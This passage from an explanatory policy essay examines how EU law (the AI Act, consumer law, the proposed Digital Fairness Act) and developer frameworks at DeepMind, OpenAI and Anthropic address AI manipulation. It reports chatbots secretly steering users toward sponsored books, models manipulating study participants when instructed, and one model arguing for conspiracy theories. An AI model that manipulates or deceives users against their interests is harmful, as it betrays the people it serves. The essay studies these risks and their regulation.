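Even if the book assistant makes no false claims, describing the sponsored novel at length and each rival in one flat sentence could count as deception, because the EU's highest court has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. In the e-book experiment, the persuading chatbot moved about half of those who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book to a sponsored one, which is hard to call a minor influence. But the case fails the harm condition, because a reader who ends up with a slightly worse novel loses only a few euros and some reading time.

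In the medicine example, harm would be easy to show, so the case would depend on the technique the assistant used. The company could argue that this was lawful persuasion if the assistant disclosed the sponsor and described the risks accurately. That defence would fail if the assistant hid the payment and left out a dangerous side effect, even if the company never meant to hurt anyone. The European Commission says the ban would cover even a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into exercising without rest or water, if the provider had taken no suitable precautions.

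The ban can apply even if the person harmed isn't the one the system misled, so a tool that steers doctors could break it by harming patients. It might not have covered Practice Fusion's pain alert, because the alert followed fixed rules that people had written, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that does only that. The American anti-kickback law applied to the payment regardless of the technology. A language model that did the same job would be an AI system, and an authority would have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm, but not that it had harmed a particular patient.

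The political chatbot is the hardest of the three cases to judge. Eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income moved support by about one percentage point, which looks like the minor influence that the Commission excludes. A company can meet the third condition by trying to distort people's decisions, even if it fails, but it is unlikely to cause much harm if it barely changes anyone's mind. A slanted answer to someone who asks whom to vote for could have a much larger effect.

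Even then, voting for a different candidate doesn't injure or impoverish the voter. The European Commission mentions harm to society, including to democracy, mainly as something that can add to the four kinds of harm it lists. But it also names elections among the settings where serious consequences are likely. An authority might win such a case if the chatbot incited violence against a minority, but an ordinary argument about taxes probably wouldn't be banned.

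The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, which imposes duties but doesn't ban them. That classification depends largely on what the provider says the system is for, and a company that secretly instructs its system to influence votes is unlikely to say so.

### Should the ban require significant harm?

Without the harm condition, regulators could fine companies up to 7% of turnover for many harmless designs. The diet app that uses invented statistics to frighten people into eating vegetables is manipulative, and so are some reminders to save money or take a walk. Regulators would have to decide which of these to pursue.

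The AI Act also has less need to cover small commercial harms, because consumer law already does. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. The secret book assistant may well break that law.

Those who want to drop the condition can point out that the Commission explains the ban partly as a way to protect people's free choices. If so, losing an informed choice is already a harm, however little damage the choice does. Steering can also be most profitable when each user loses too little to complain. And some harms appear late, as with Acemoglu and colleagues' "glossy" products. The words "reasonably likely" let an authority act before such harms appear, but only if it can predict them.

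The objection is strongest for politics. If a shopping chatbot doesn't meet the ban's harm condition, consumer law usually still applies. But consumer law covers selling, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that misleads voters without trying to sell them anything. EU rules on political advertising may cover some of these cases, but there may be no law that covers the rest.

### Awareness of automation bias

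Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice too readily, and can override the output. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Spain's VioGén does this, though it is debatable whether a score with preset weights counts as AI.

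None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The first were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay may matter less if deployers meet the duty with a training course. Planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their course on AI. A coloured light that marked doubtful advice helped doctors in the follow-up trial, and access to family records helped Allegheny County's call screeners. Features like these give people a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, and a provider could use them to satisfy Article 14.

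The duty also addresses only over-reliance on advice. People sometimes reject good advice, as clinicians in Nairobi often did, and an overseer who hears only about automation bias might reject even more of it.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would close part of the gap for small commercial harms. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states have yet to take positions on it, and it would start to apply 12 months after entering into force.

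Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Article 10 ban doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover the assistant that secretly promotes a cheap book. It is less certain that a chatbot's choice of arguments counts as part of how a trader designs or operates an interface. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

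The proposal also has rules for AI agents that can buy things on a consumer's behalf. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use people would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user has chosen. The disclosure is meant to stop shopping agents from becoming what Dolejš calls "double agents" in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

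Salvi and colleagues came close to testing that rule when they revealed which books had a sponsor, and few people then gave up their book. Disclosure would probably change few individual purchases, since the agent has already chosen which products to show and how to describe them by the time it discloses the payment.

The rule might do more by changing companies' incentives. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy groceries without asking the user, while one that takes commissions would have to ask each time. If people value the convenience, sponsorship becomes less profitable. But the rule doesn't cover financial services, where a conflict of interest can cost people far more than it does with groceries.

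In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. She cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. The assessment also favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising omits this ban and instead protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data.

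### Google DeepMind's threshold

Some developers have made commitments that don't depend on any of these laws. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are still voluntary.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that somebody could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety review before release. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, it does not restrict the instructions a shop gives to a less capable model. An assistant could steer millions of book buyers without coming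 near it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the company's researchers tested how manipulative a model is in experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants talked with the model about public policy, finance and health. The model manipulated people when told to, and it changed what some of them believed and did. Results differed between topics and countries, so a model that seems harmless when discussing health with people in Britain may still be harmful when discussing investments with people in India.

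How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that giving a model psychological tactics on top of a hidden aim made no detectable difference. A developer that only counts manipulative phrases could therefore approve a model that steers people effectively in neutral language.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

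OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any of them after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the framework covers only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't fit the criteria. The company said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

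The evidence on political persuasion gives OpenAI's reasoning some support. Effects on opinion fade, and hidden arguments in everyday conversations have almost no effect. But the decision replaced a limit on which models OpenAI could release with limits on how people may use them. The framework would no longer require OpenAI to withhold a future model because it was far more persuasive. The framework was never meant to address harms too small to be catastrophic, such as a steady bias towards sponsors.

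### Rules for the models themselves

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. It also tells them not to help manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, though they may write general political arguments. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further in limiting what businesses that deploy Claude may ask of it. A business can restrict what Claude talks about or give it another name, but Claude should refuse to manipulate users against their interests, even if the business instructs it to.

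Such rules work only as well as models are trained to follow them. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, models from both companies promoted sponsored books when told to. Claude Opus 4.6 also argued for conspiracy theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. A refusal like GPT-5.2's protects the user during the conversation, which a regulator cannot do.

The rules are also weakest where the developer deploys the model itself. Anthropic can refuse to let a bookshop use Claude against its customers' interests, but in its own app Anthropic writes both the rules and the instructions. If it wanted Claude to favour a product there, it could change Claude's constitution first.
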